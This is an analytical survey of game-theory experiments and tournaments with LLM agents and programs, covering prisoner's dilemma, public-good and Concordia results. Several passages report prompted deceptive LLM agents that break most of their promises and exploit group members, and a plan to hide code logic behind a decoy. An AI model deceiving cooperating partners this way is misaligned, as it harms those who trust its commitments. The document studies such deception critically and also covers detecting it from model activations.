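In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is still dominant when players can exchange messages because, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval*, the messages are not binding. Over many rounds, though, an agent can use a message to explain a defection or announce its next move. If the message changes how its opponent plays, both agents' payoffs change, and so does the meta-game.

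### Messages in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

A November 2026 study from Columbia University, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested this with agents that all ran Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, and differed only in their instructions. Neutral agents pursued their own long-run interest. Benevolent agents were instructed to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own, to avoid deception, and to defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and were allowed to mislead.

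Each pairing of types played 15 games with messages and 15 without. A game lasted 30 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and every move had a 10% chance of switching to its opposite. After choosing its move, an agent wrote a message that the opponent read before the next round.

The researchers published one payoff table:

| Row agent's payoff per round | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
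|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The table doesn't say which condition it covers, but its values match only the games with messages. In that table, benevolent agents earn slightly more than neutral agents against neutral opponents, so an all-neutral population is not stable. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the bootstrap samples.

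#### Dominance by a hundredth of a point

In these averages, the benevolent type strictly dominates the other two. It scores at least 0.23 higher than the deceptive type against every type of opponent. It scores 0.13 higher than the neutral type against deceptive opponents, 0.06 higher against benevolent ones, and only 0.01 higher against neutral ones.

Over the 450 rounds in 15 games, a lead of 0.01 per round is about 4.5 points. An accidental defection against a cooperating opponent gains a player 2 points before any retaliation, so three extra accidents could produce the whole lead. Each player's moves switch by accident 45 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so chance could easily produce a lead of this size.

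The researchers drew 2,000 bootstrap samples and checked which populations were stable under replicator dynamics. With messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples. This figure depends mainly on the benevolent agents' lead of 0.06 against benevolent opponents, because stability requires only that they do best against their own type. Whether an all-neutral population is also stable depends on their lead of 0.01 against neutral opponents. If neutral agents instead led by 0.02 there, both populations would be stable, and benevolent agents would spread only if they started as more than 25% of the population.

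The evidence against the deceptive type is much stronger. Both other types in the table strictly dominate it, and selection removed it when agents could exchange messages. Without messages, an all-deceptive population was stable in 26% of the samples.

Running 100 games instead of 15 would cut the standard error of each average in the Columbia table by about 60%, but chance variation in the number of accidents could still shift an average by about 0.01. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses 100 games per condition, in a design where agents see each other's messages before they move.

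#### How benevolent the winners were

The benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds with messages and 28% without. Their payoffs show that they also defected more often than the neutral agents they played. In those games, the benevolent agents earned an average of 2.34 points per round and the neutral agents earned 1.84. Two players' payoffs differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, in which case the defector earns 5 points more. The gap of 0.50 therefore means that the benevolent agents' defection rate was 10 percentage points higher. By the same calculation, they defected slightly more often than their deceptive opponents.

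The likely cause is the instruction to resist exploitation, combined with accidental defections that look like exploitation. Selection towards benevolent agents also lowers the population's payoffs, because they earn 1.90 among themselves, 18% less than the 2.33 that neutral agents do. The researchers describe the change as a flow towards benevolent cooperators, but the payoffs look more like a small prisoner's dilemma between two sets of instructions.

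Messages helped honest agents return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. Neutral agents did so 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Neutral agents broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate and benevolent agents broke none, so their opponents had reason to believe them. Deceptive agents broke 84% of theirs, and their opponents soon stopped cooperating with them.

The scoring may also affect the ranking. The prompt gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round, which implies an average length of 3.3 rounds. Under that rule, the first three rounds carry 66% of the expected weight, but they carry only 10% in a plain average over 30 rounds. Tewolde and colleagues warn against plain averages because the resulting scores are for a different game from the one the prompt describes. Weighting the rounds by the stated probability would show whether benevolent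 agents still come first.

### A deceiver in a public good game

Agents of the same three types also played a game in groups of four, with messages sent to the whole group. Each round, every agent chose either to harvest apples or to clean up waste. The harvesters divided the apples and the cleaners got nothing, but too much waste reduced the harvest. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so two agents had to clean to keep it steady.

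Most of the published results are for groups with one agent of a different type:

| Group | Lone agent, with messages | Each of the others | Lone agent, no messages | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.72 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.64 |

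When agents could exchange messages, a lone deceiver among benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round, while the others earned 1.38 each. Its lead was about three and a half times as large as without messages. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when they received messages, which kept up the harvest for the deceiver.

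Without messages, a neutral agent among benevolent ones earned slightly more than a deceptive one (4.03 compared with 3.76). When agents could exchange messages, the neutral agent's payoff fell to 1.50 and the deceptive agent's nearly doubled.

These payoffs suggest that deceivers would spread in a large benevolent population divided at random into groups of four. A rare deceiver would nearly always be grouped with three benevolent agents and earn 7.13. Most benevolent agents would be in groups without a deceiver, and such a group would need to earn a total of 28.5 per round for its members to match the deceiver's payoff. No group in the table earned more than 11.5.

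It is less certain that deceivers would then take over completely. A lone benevolent agent earned much less than the three deceivers around it, and the researchers conclude that it could not invade a group of them. But its success under selection would depend on how its payoff compares with that of a typical deceiver, which would be in a group of four deceivers, and the table has no payoffs for such groups.

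As in the public goods games discussed earlier, agents cannot withdraw their help from one free rider alone. The type that is strictly dominated in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore exploit both other types here, even though its model and instructions are the same in both games.

### Programs that read each other

Reading an opponent's code can change which strategies are dominant, even in a single round. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, from 2004, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a pool of CliqueBot and always-defect, two CliqueBots earn 3 each, and players in every other pairing earn 1 each. CliqueBot therefore weakly dominates always-defect, although defecting still strictly dominates cooperating as a move.

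CliqueBot defects if its opponent's code differs even trivially from its own. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse a less rigid program, DupocBot, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the length limit is high enough, two copies cooperate. No program can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will too.

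They put DupocBot in a pool of eight hand-written programs, including always-cooperate and always-defect. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium, but replicator dynamics reached full cooperation from every random starting mix they simulated. This is partly because, in the published outcomes, DupocBot earns less than always-defect only against always-cooperate, and at least as much against the other seven programs. Two of DupocBot's results depend on an unsolved problem about proof length, for which the researchers adopt a working assumption.

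The starting mix affected which programs survived. Sometimes only DupocBot remained. More often it shared the population with always-cooperate and with a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates with always-cooperate. These three always cooperate with one another, so selection favors none of them. However, always-defect could invade a population of only always-cooperate, though not one of only DupocBot.

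Duclaux and colleagues also prove that access to code does not change the outcomes of pure equilibria if each player can replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome is still mutual defection. Their experiments with partial access are consistent with this result, as programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other. A promise in a one-round game does not protect the other player from defection, because a player can send the same message whether it then cooperates or defects.

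### Programs written by a language model

The December 2025 study *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* used the language model Kimi-K2 to write the programs. Each contest had ten stages. At every stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words, and turned it into Python code. The program then played ten rounds of the base game with access to the opponent's current code. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

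The agents had one of three objectives:

- Payoff maximisers tried to get the highest score and protect it.
- Cooperative maximisers also wanted a high score, but were to cooperate where possible and avoid deception.
- Deceptive maximisers could mislead the opponent, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

The two base games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. The study shows the payoffs of each pairing in a bar chart, without the numbers. All three types generally earned the most against cooperative maximisers, which the other two types exploited only moderately.

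The researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator equation:

| Base game | Populations that selection can end in |
|---|---|
| Coin Game | All payoff maximisers |
| Prisoner's dilemma | All cooperative or all deceptive |

In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, no type was dominant and the result depended on the starting mix, because the cooperative and deceptive types are each the best reply to themselves, as tit-for-tat and always-defect are.

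#### How much the programs used the code

Kimi-K2 can read such programs fairly well. In a separate test on 239 prisoner's dilemma strategies, it predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. It was right 83% of the time even after the researchers scrambled the names in the code.

The programs made little use of the opponent's code after the first stage. The agents mostly adapted between stages, when they saw the opponent's last program, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. The study had no comparison group without access to code, so it can't show how much that access changed the outcome. Ordinary reciprocity might explain much of the cooperation. Running the same three objectives with the programs hidden would show whether it does.

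Deception was also less successful in practice than in the agents' plans. In one Coin Game contest, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function resembling a simpler rule, but its published program contains the prediction without the decoy. GPT-4o classified tactics using both the written plan and the code, so some of the "feints" it counted may never have reached the opponent.

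The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, a looser version of CliqueBot. The two programs in each match came from separate requests. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. But these programs played only each other, so the test does not show whether a program that merely looks similar could exploit them.

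### Selection among models with the same goal

In both studies of language-model agents, the researchers assigned the agents' types. Tewolde and colleagues instead told six models to maximise their own points and applied selection to the models themselves. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which was entered both with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas under several sets of rules.

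The table shows average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what everyone earns if all cooperate:

| Rules | Equal shares of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same opponents | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New opponents each round, with their recent moves visible | 0.32 | – |
| The same, with information about those opponents' past partners | 0.23 | – |
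| A mediator who can move on the players' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts that attach payments to moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made poor outcomes slightly worse in single rounds, but led to almost full cooperation under three other sets of rules. A mediator follows a published rule that depends on which players have handed their decisions over to it. Unlike a promise, the rule makes cooperation depend on what others have committed to.

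When agents could also see the records of their opponents' past partners, average payoffs fell in all four games, though mostly in one. The models may have had trouble using long histories. The researchers did not apply selection to these two sets of rules, because opponents changed every round and the results could not form a normal payoff table.

The model rankings changed with the mix of models in the population. In one public good simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B ranked second of the six models when all had equal shares of the population and fifth after selection. It had done well against models that later became rare.

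Repeated rounds also restored cooperation in the public good game, where average payoffs rose from 33% of the possible gain to 99% after selection. The apparent conflict with the Columbia deceiver's success may be due to the setup. Groups had three players, and each contribution was worth half a unit to every player, so withdrawing it was a noticeable punishment. The pool also had no agent instructed to deceive. Tewolde and colleagues started selection only from equal shares, and they note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these rules, so a pool with more determined defectors could end differently.

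### Small models and instructed types

An instructed deceiver is a reasonable stand-in for a deployed agent whose user has told it to mislead. The Columbia study is good evidence that such an agent can profit from messages when others can't exclude it, since one clear case shows that this is possible. It is little evidence of how often deployed agents would lie without being told to, because the researchers chose the types of agent and how many of each to include. They suggest letting types emerge through selection as a next step.

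The deceiver's profit may differ against stronger models. The prompts listed every agent's past moves, so the Gemma agents could have compared the deceiver's promises with its record, yet they kept cleaning. A more capable model might notice the lies sooner, although it would still have to decide whether to let the harvest collapse. An evaluator could test this by keeping the deceiver and replacing the other three agents with a stronger model.

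Models can also differ under identical instructions. In the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, while the newer models nearly always defected. A ranking of "neutral", "benevolent" and "deceptive" agents built on one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same three prompts would rank on another. Even for Gemma, the bootstrap accounts only for variation between games. A differently worded benevolent prompt, perhaps one without the sentence about defending its score, could produce a much more cooperative agent and change the payoff table by far more than 0.01.

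An advantage of small open models is that researchers can examine their internal activity. The Columbia team tried to separate deliberate defections from accidental ones in rounds where a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated them perfectly, while one trained on the agent's written reasoning did no better than chance. Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidents, so the perfect score needs confirmation on more cases. An opponent in a deployed system would normally see only the promise and the move, not the activations or the reasoning.

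## Tournaments and contests

The organiser of a tournament accepts the pool that people submit instead of choosing it, and usually ranks the entries by uniform score. The best-known examples are two contests in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Tit-for-tat won both, and many people concluded that it was a good strategy in general. Later researchers rescored and reran the contests, which makes them the best-documented case of a winner whose success depended on the other entries.

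### Tit-for-tat's two victories

For the first tournament, fourteen experts submitted programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every program, including its own copy, with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore earn 600 points each. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat came first with an average of about 504 points per match. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first.

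Nice programs earn about 600 points against each other, so their order depended on how they did against the other seven programs. Axelrod called two of those seven, Downing and Graaskamp, "kingmakers". Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the full table of scores, from which anyone can recalculate the averages without the kingmakers:

| Program | Full field | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
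|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504.5 | 497.9 | 497.9 | 490.3 |
| T&C | 500.5 | 514.1 | 493.3 | 507.4 |
| NY | 485.9 | 489.6 | 509.3 | 515.2 |
| S&R | 477.7 | 489.1 | 497.6 | 511.3 |

Without Graaskamp, the program labelled T&C would have won, and without Downing, NY would have won. With both removed, tit-for-tat would have come eighth, behind all the other nice programs. Tit-for-tat had earned 597 points against each of them, while the other nice programs earned between 158 and 433, except for T&C against Downing.

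The table also shows that everyone fielding tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, because tit-for-tat earned 600 points against its own copy and no program earned more than that against it. This result does not depend on the kingmakers, but the same is true of six other nice programs. Tit-for-tat was not dominant, because it earned 597 points against Downing and another program earned 704 against the same opponent.

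The second tournament had 63 programs, written by people who had seen an analysis of the first. Each pair played five matches of different lengths, which were not given to the programs in advance. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The original runner-up, with an error in its code corrected by the researchers, usually did much worse and ranked twelfth by average score.

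Those percentages show how much luck mattered with the field held fixed. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from later decades, they found that the original field had especially favoured tit-for-tat, which was hard to displace while the original entries made up most of the field.

### Format and scoring

Rapoport and colleagues also applied a different format to the first tournament, using the original scores. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and the winner of each group went on to a final. Across all 756,756 possible group assignments, T&C won 30.0% of the tournaments, S&R 24.8% and tit-for-tat 11.0%, although tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program.

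About 85% of the finalists were nice programs. Downing reached 21% of the finals and Graaskamp 12%, so at least two-thirds of the finals had no kingmaker to give tit-for-tat its usual advantage. Scores between nice programs differ very little. For example, tit-for-tat scored 595 and T&C scored 600 when they played each other. The new format therefore shows that tit-for-tat's first place was fragile, but not that T&C was much better.

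The scoring rule matters more. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in any match, so it comes last if the organiser counts wins. The program with the most wins, 12, came eleventh on points. Across the 15 programs, the rank correlation between points and wins was −0.10, so the two rankings were practically unrelated. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional errors in the moves, the correlation was −0.45, so programs with more wins tended to have fewer points.

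The 2004 tournament allowed people to submit several programs. According to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), a team of entries from Southampton University won with a strategy that was not based on reciprocity. A team can win on points if some members sacrifice their own scores to raise another member's. The winner's average score then depends on teammates that a user of the program would not find outside the tournament.

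### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma called zero-determinant strategies. Such a strategy looks only at the last round and sets its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. With the right probabilities, it fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* writes this relation as

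π_opponent = *l* + *s*(π_self − *l*).

One extortionate version sets *l* = 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and *s* = ½. Its gain above 1 is then always twice its opponent's gain. If the opponent averages 2 points per round, the extortioner averages 3.

The same equation implies that two copies of an extortioner earn only 1 each, because each one's gain must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' long-run payoffs equal, so a match between it and an extortioner also ends up at 1 each. Two copies of tit-for-tat earn 3 each. An extortioner therefore does well on points only if the field has enough opponents that give in.

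*Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2012) reports a small tournament, held after the discovery of zero-determinant strategies, in which some of these strategies did well. Later work has not generally confirmed this success, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024). *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that extortionate strategies do very well head to head but poorly in large evolving populations, where generous strategies replace them.

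### Thousands of sampled fields

Sampling many fields can reduce the influence of any single one. Glynatsi and colleagues collected 195 strategies from an open-source library and drew 11,400 random fields of between 3 and 195 strategies. Each field played four kinds of tournament, for 45,600 tournaments in all. Some had a fixed number of rounds, some had a random ending, and half had noise.

To compare fields of different sizes, the researchers used a normalised rank, which is 0 for the winner and 1 for the last-placed strategy. They then took each strategy's median over all its tournaments. The results below cover tournaments in which the chances of noise and of ending were at most 10% per round:

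| Tournament | Best strategy | Its median rank | Median rank of "Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Evolved HMM 5 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Fixed length, noise | DBS | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Random ending | Evolved FSM 16 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| Random ending, noise | Raider | 0.022 | 0.048 |

Tit-for-tat is not among the top 15 in any of the four. An earlier study with a similar library, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit-for-tat never won.

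The strategy in the last column is a small program that an evolutionary algorithm trained in noisy matches. It is the only one in the top 15 for all four kinds of tournament, and its worst median rank, 0.048, is about sixth place in a field of 100. This makes it a much better candidate for a good general strategy than tit-for-tat, though a high average rank does not make it dominant.

Its success may also depend on the library. The library's trained strategies learned by playing against other strategies in it. Ten of the top 15 strategies in the fixed-length tournaments were trained this way. The random fields were also all drawn from the library. Sampling many fields shows that a ranking holds when different library members take part, but a new kind of strategy could still change it.

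Strategies that cooperated more tended to rank higher in fixed-length tournaments without noise, with a correlation of 0.32, but lower when there was noise, with a correlation of similar size. In most kinds of tournament, winners cooperated about as often as the average entrant. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this may explain tit-for-tat's early success, since copying an opponent's moves brings a strategy's cooperation rate close to that average.

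### Language models against fixed rules

The entries in these tournaments were programs, but in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models choose each move. Most of their tournaments started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten fixed rules, a Google Gemini model and an OpenAI model. The models received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round.

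After every agent had played every other, the number of copies of each type changed. The new number was

old number × (type's average score per move / mean score of all types)²,

rounded to a whole number and adjusted to keep the population constant. The starting population and four updates gave five phases. The final numbers were:

| Chance of ending after each round | Models | Gemini | OpenAI | Most common type |
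|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Older | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| 25% | Older | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| 10% | Newer | 2 | 3 | Bayesian rule (7) |
| 25% | Newer | 2 | 2 | All equal (2) |
| 75% | Newer | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| 10%, random agent kept in the population | Newer | 3 | 2 | Bayesian rule and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |

The newer models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, both long superseded. The Bayesian rule estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best response to that strategy. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after its opponent defects.

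#### Why the 75% result is clear

Theory explains the result at 75%. If *p* is the chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 1/*p* rounds on average, and the earlier formulas for *n* rounds apply with *n* = 1/*p*. Always-defect therefore strictly dominates tit-for-tat whenever *p* is above ½, or when matches average fewer than two rounds. At 75%, always-defect earns 5.33 against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat earns 4 against itself. At 10%, the average payoffs match those in the ten-round table, where neither strategy dominates.

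Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves at 75%, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out. The only survivors were Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection and so also defects throughout against Gemini.

#### Small populations and rounding

The other population changes are much weaker evidence. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and rounding hides moderate differences in score. Apart from any final adjustment to the population size, a type with two copies keeps exactly two unless it scores at least 12% above the mean or more than 13% below it. They describe 25% as a stable "sweet spot" because the population hardly changed, but in matches of about four rounds, few types may have scored far enough from the mean to gain or lose a copy.

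Rounding may also have affected a seventh tournament, the "LLM Showdown", in which Claude 3 Haiku joined the two newer models, the Bayesian rule and a random agent. Each of the five types started with four copies, and matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Gemini and the Bayesian rule finished with six copies each, Claude with five, GPT-4o mini with three and the random agent with none.

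GPT-4o mini fell from five copies to three in a single update, but scoring less than 2% below Claude, Gemini and the Bayesian rule could have produced the whole drop. Suppose it had averaged 2.85 points per move in that phase, while those three averaged 2.9 and the random agent 1.5. After rounding, the update rule would give Claude five copies, GPT-4o mini, Gemini and the Bayesian rule six each, and the random agent none. That makes 23 agents, three too many, and the rule removes all the surplus from the surviving type with the lowest score. GPT-4o mini would be left with three copies, as in the published table.

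#### A tournament with 240 classical strategies

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. Matches lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing played 20 times. They conclude that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies, with an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round".

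This only weakly supports the conclusion. Singh and colleagues do not name the models or publish a ranking, and a count of wins would put tit-for-tat last in Axelrod's first tournament. Some of their numbers also conflict with the stated payoffs. Against opponents that kept the same strategy, the models reportedly cooperated in 81.4% of moves and earned an average of 4.25 points per round. Cooperating earns at most 3 points and defecting at most 5, so the average could not exceed 3.37.

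The study also compared how quickly the best model and ten people adapted when an opponent changed strategy during the match. According to its results table, the model took 3.7 rounds and the people took 5.4, but elsewhere the paper describes the models as slower than people.

#### What held across fields

Rankings changed with the field and the rules, but some patterns of behaviour were steadier. OpenAI's model cooperated more often than Google's in all seven tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, whether it did better or worse. This suggests that a model's behavioural tendencies may carry over to a new field more reliably than its rank.

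Being ready to retaliate also helped against many different sets of opponents. In all four kinds of tournament that Glynatsi and colleagues studied, strategies tended to rank lower the more often they cooperated right after an opponent had exploited them. Never defecting first was a less general advantage, which was clear in Axelrod's long matches without noise but disappears in matches that are likely to end after one round.

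### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested agents against opponents that their designers had not seen. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

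All agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams could not buy a better one. Teams wrote only the surrounding code, which could manage the agent's memory, do calculations and choose prompts for the model. The ranking therefore compares ways of using one small model, and the best code for Gemma 2 may not be the best for a stronger model.

The agents interacted through written text in five kinds of situation. They haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. Another language model acted as game master and determined the outcomes of their actions.

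In "resident" scenarios, copies of the entry filled most of the seats and the organisers' own characters filled the rest. This tested whether the entry cooperates with itself and withstands a few exploiters. In "visitor" scenarios, the entry was in the minority and had to fit in with the others' habits. A single average over opponents would mix these two abilities.

Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then evaluated the final versions on 14 hidden scenarios with hidden co-players. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. This score is not a rate of cooperation. Because the maximum may be out of reach with some co-players, the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent", is a more useful comparison, and only five agents clearly beat it.

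#### Four ways to rank the entries

Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo, which, as noted earlier, is sensitive to copied opponents. They also used three voting rules, which treat each set of results, such as the scores from one scenario, as a voter that ranks agents by score. For each pair of agents, the rules consider which one more voters rank higher and by what margin.

- Copeland's method gives an agent one point for each agent it beats and half a point for each tie.
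- Ranked pairs sorts the pairwise victories from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts them in that order, skipping any that would create a cycle with those already accepted.
- Maximal lotteries treats the margins as payoffs in a zero-sum game and finds an equilibrium mixture of agents. No other agent beats this mixture on average. The contest used an iterative version, which ranks the agents in the mixture first, removes them and repeats the calculation for the rest.

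The five best entries by Elo then met in a final, together with the baseline. The first four columns show each agent's rank among all 26 agents, and the last two show its rank in the final:

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final, Elo | Final, all three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 | 4 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
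| Super agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 | 5 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Baseline | 16 | 15 (tied) | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 | 6 |

Smith and colleagues' statement that all the methods agreed on the top three is true of the final, but in the full field only MegaMind was in the top three under every method.

The agreement in the final is also weaker support than it looks. The Copeland scores were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each agent beat every agent ranked below it. With no cycles, all three voting rules must produce the same order. Their agreement therefore counts as one result, and Elo's top three counts as a second.

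In the full field, MegaMind's Copeland score of 25 means it beat all 25 other agents. Ranked pairs should therefore have put it alone in first place, but the published table shows a tie for first. The Copeland and ranked-pairs tables seem to use different sets of comparisons, so some of the apparent disagreement between methods may come from that difference rather than from the voting rules.

#### The favourite came last

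MegaMind had the highest Elo rating in the first phase and the lowest in the final, below even the baseline. In the first phase it was 24 points ahead of Cgcal, the eventual winner, which implies a 53% chance of beating Cgcal. In the final, Cgcal was 128 points ahead, which implies a 68% chance of beating MegaMind. The change of co-players in the final may explain the reversal, but chance may also have contributed because the first-phase differences were so small. The published results can't separate the two explanations.

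The choice of ranking method could have changed the winner of the contest. Ranked pairs put Cgcal eighth in the first phase, so Cgcal would have missed the final if the organisers had used that method to choose the five finalists. Similarly, T&C succeeded in the two-stage version of Axelrod's tournament because the rule for entering the final changed which opponents mattered.

#### What hidden co-players add

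A closed payoff table records how agents do against opponents in the pool. If designers can see those opponents during development, they can fit their agents to them, and the table doesn't show whether the agents would do equally well against others. Playing the agents against co-players hidden from the designers tests this directly.

Several Concordia participants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. However, participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, and the hidden scenarios may also have been harder. Running the same agents on new public and hidden scenarios of equal difficulty would show how much of the drop came from overfitting.

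The organisers still chose the pool of hidden co-players, basing them on patterns such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. They designed most scenarios to reward agents that found opportunities for mutual gain, and told the teams so. A good score is therefore evidence that an agent can cooperate with unfamiliar partners of these kinds, but weaker evidence of how it would do among determined exploiters.

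The contest also limited each participant to one team and one entry, which prevented a repeat of the 2004 team victory. Two entries still tried to recognise their own copies, an ability that would be useful in resident scenarios. These entries ranked 20th and 23rd by Elo.

#### What is lost without an equilibrium

The contest's ratings do not show whether people would keep using Cgcal after seeing that it had won. To find out, an analyst would need to compare what Cgcal earns in a group of its own copies with what a single user would earn by bringing a different agent into that group. If Fluffyagent earned more in that group than Cgcal did, for example, some users would switch to it.

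Maximal lotteries computes an equilibrium, but its payoffs are the margins by which the contest's results favor one agent over another, not what users earn when they choose agents to play one another. When each result only ranks the agents, the results also don't show how large a gain is.

The organisers wanted agents that cooperate with strangers. An average over varied strangers measures that more directly than stability among users who have all studied the same results, so an equilibrium would not necessarily be a better way to award the prize. But a firm choosing an agent would want to know both the average and whether the choice is stable. The resident and visitor seats already come close to the matches that a stability test needs, and the organisers released the code and the entries, so another team could rerun the final and publish the average payoff for each combination of agents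 and seats.

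## Measuring how varied the strategies in a pool are

A tournament with 25 entries may contain far fewer than 25 strategies. Agents can differ in name (they use different models or prompts), in behaviour (they make different moves in the same situation) or in payoffs (they earn different amounts against the same opponents). A pool can be varied in one respect and uniform in another.

Suppose an evaluator enters four language models in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Models A and B play tit-for-tat. Model C plays grim trigger, which defects in every round after its opponent first defects. Model D always cooperates. The four models use three different strategies, but they all earn 30 in every match because none of them defects first.

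The evaluator then adds suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection. Against it, always-cooperate earns 27, tit-for-tat 25 and grim trigger 13. Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns exploiting each other, whereas grim trigger responds to the opening defection by defecting in every later round. C and D follow the same rules as before, but their payoffs differ from tit-for-tat's only when an opponent defects first. A and B still earn the same, as they would against any opponent.

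### Conditional cooperation rates

An agent's overall cooperation rate is a poor measure of its behaviour. In a ten-round game, tit-for-tat cooperates in every round against a copy of itself but only in one against always-defect, so its overall rate depends mostly on its opponents.

Payne and Alloui-Cros instead calculated how often each agent cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table compares some of their results with the rates that simple rules prescribe. In every match in the table, each round had a 10% chance of being the last.

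| Agent | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
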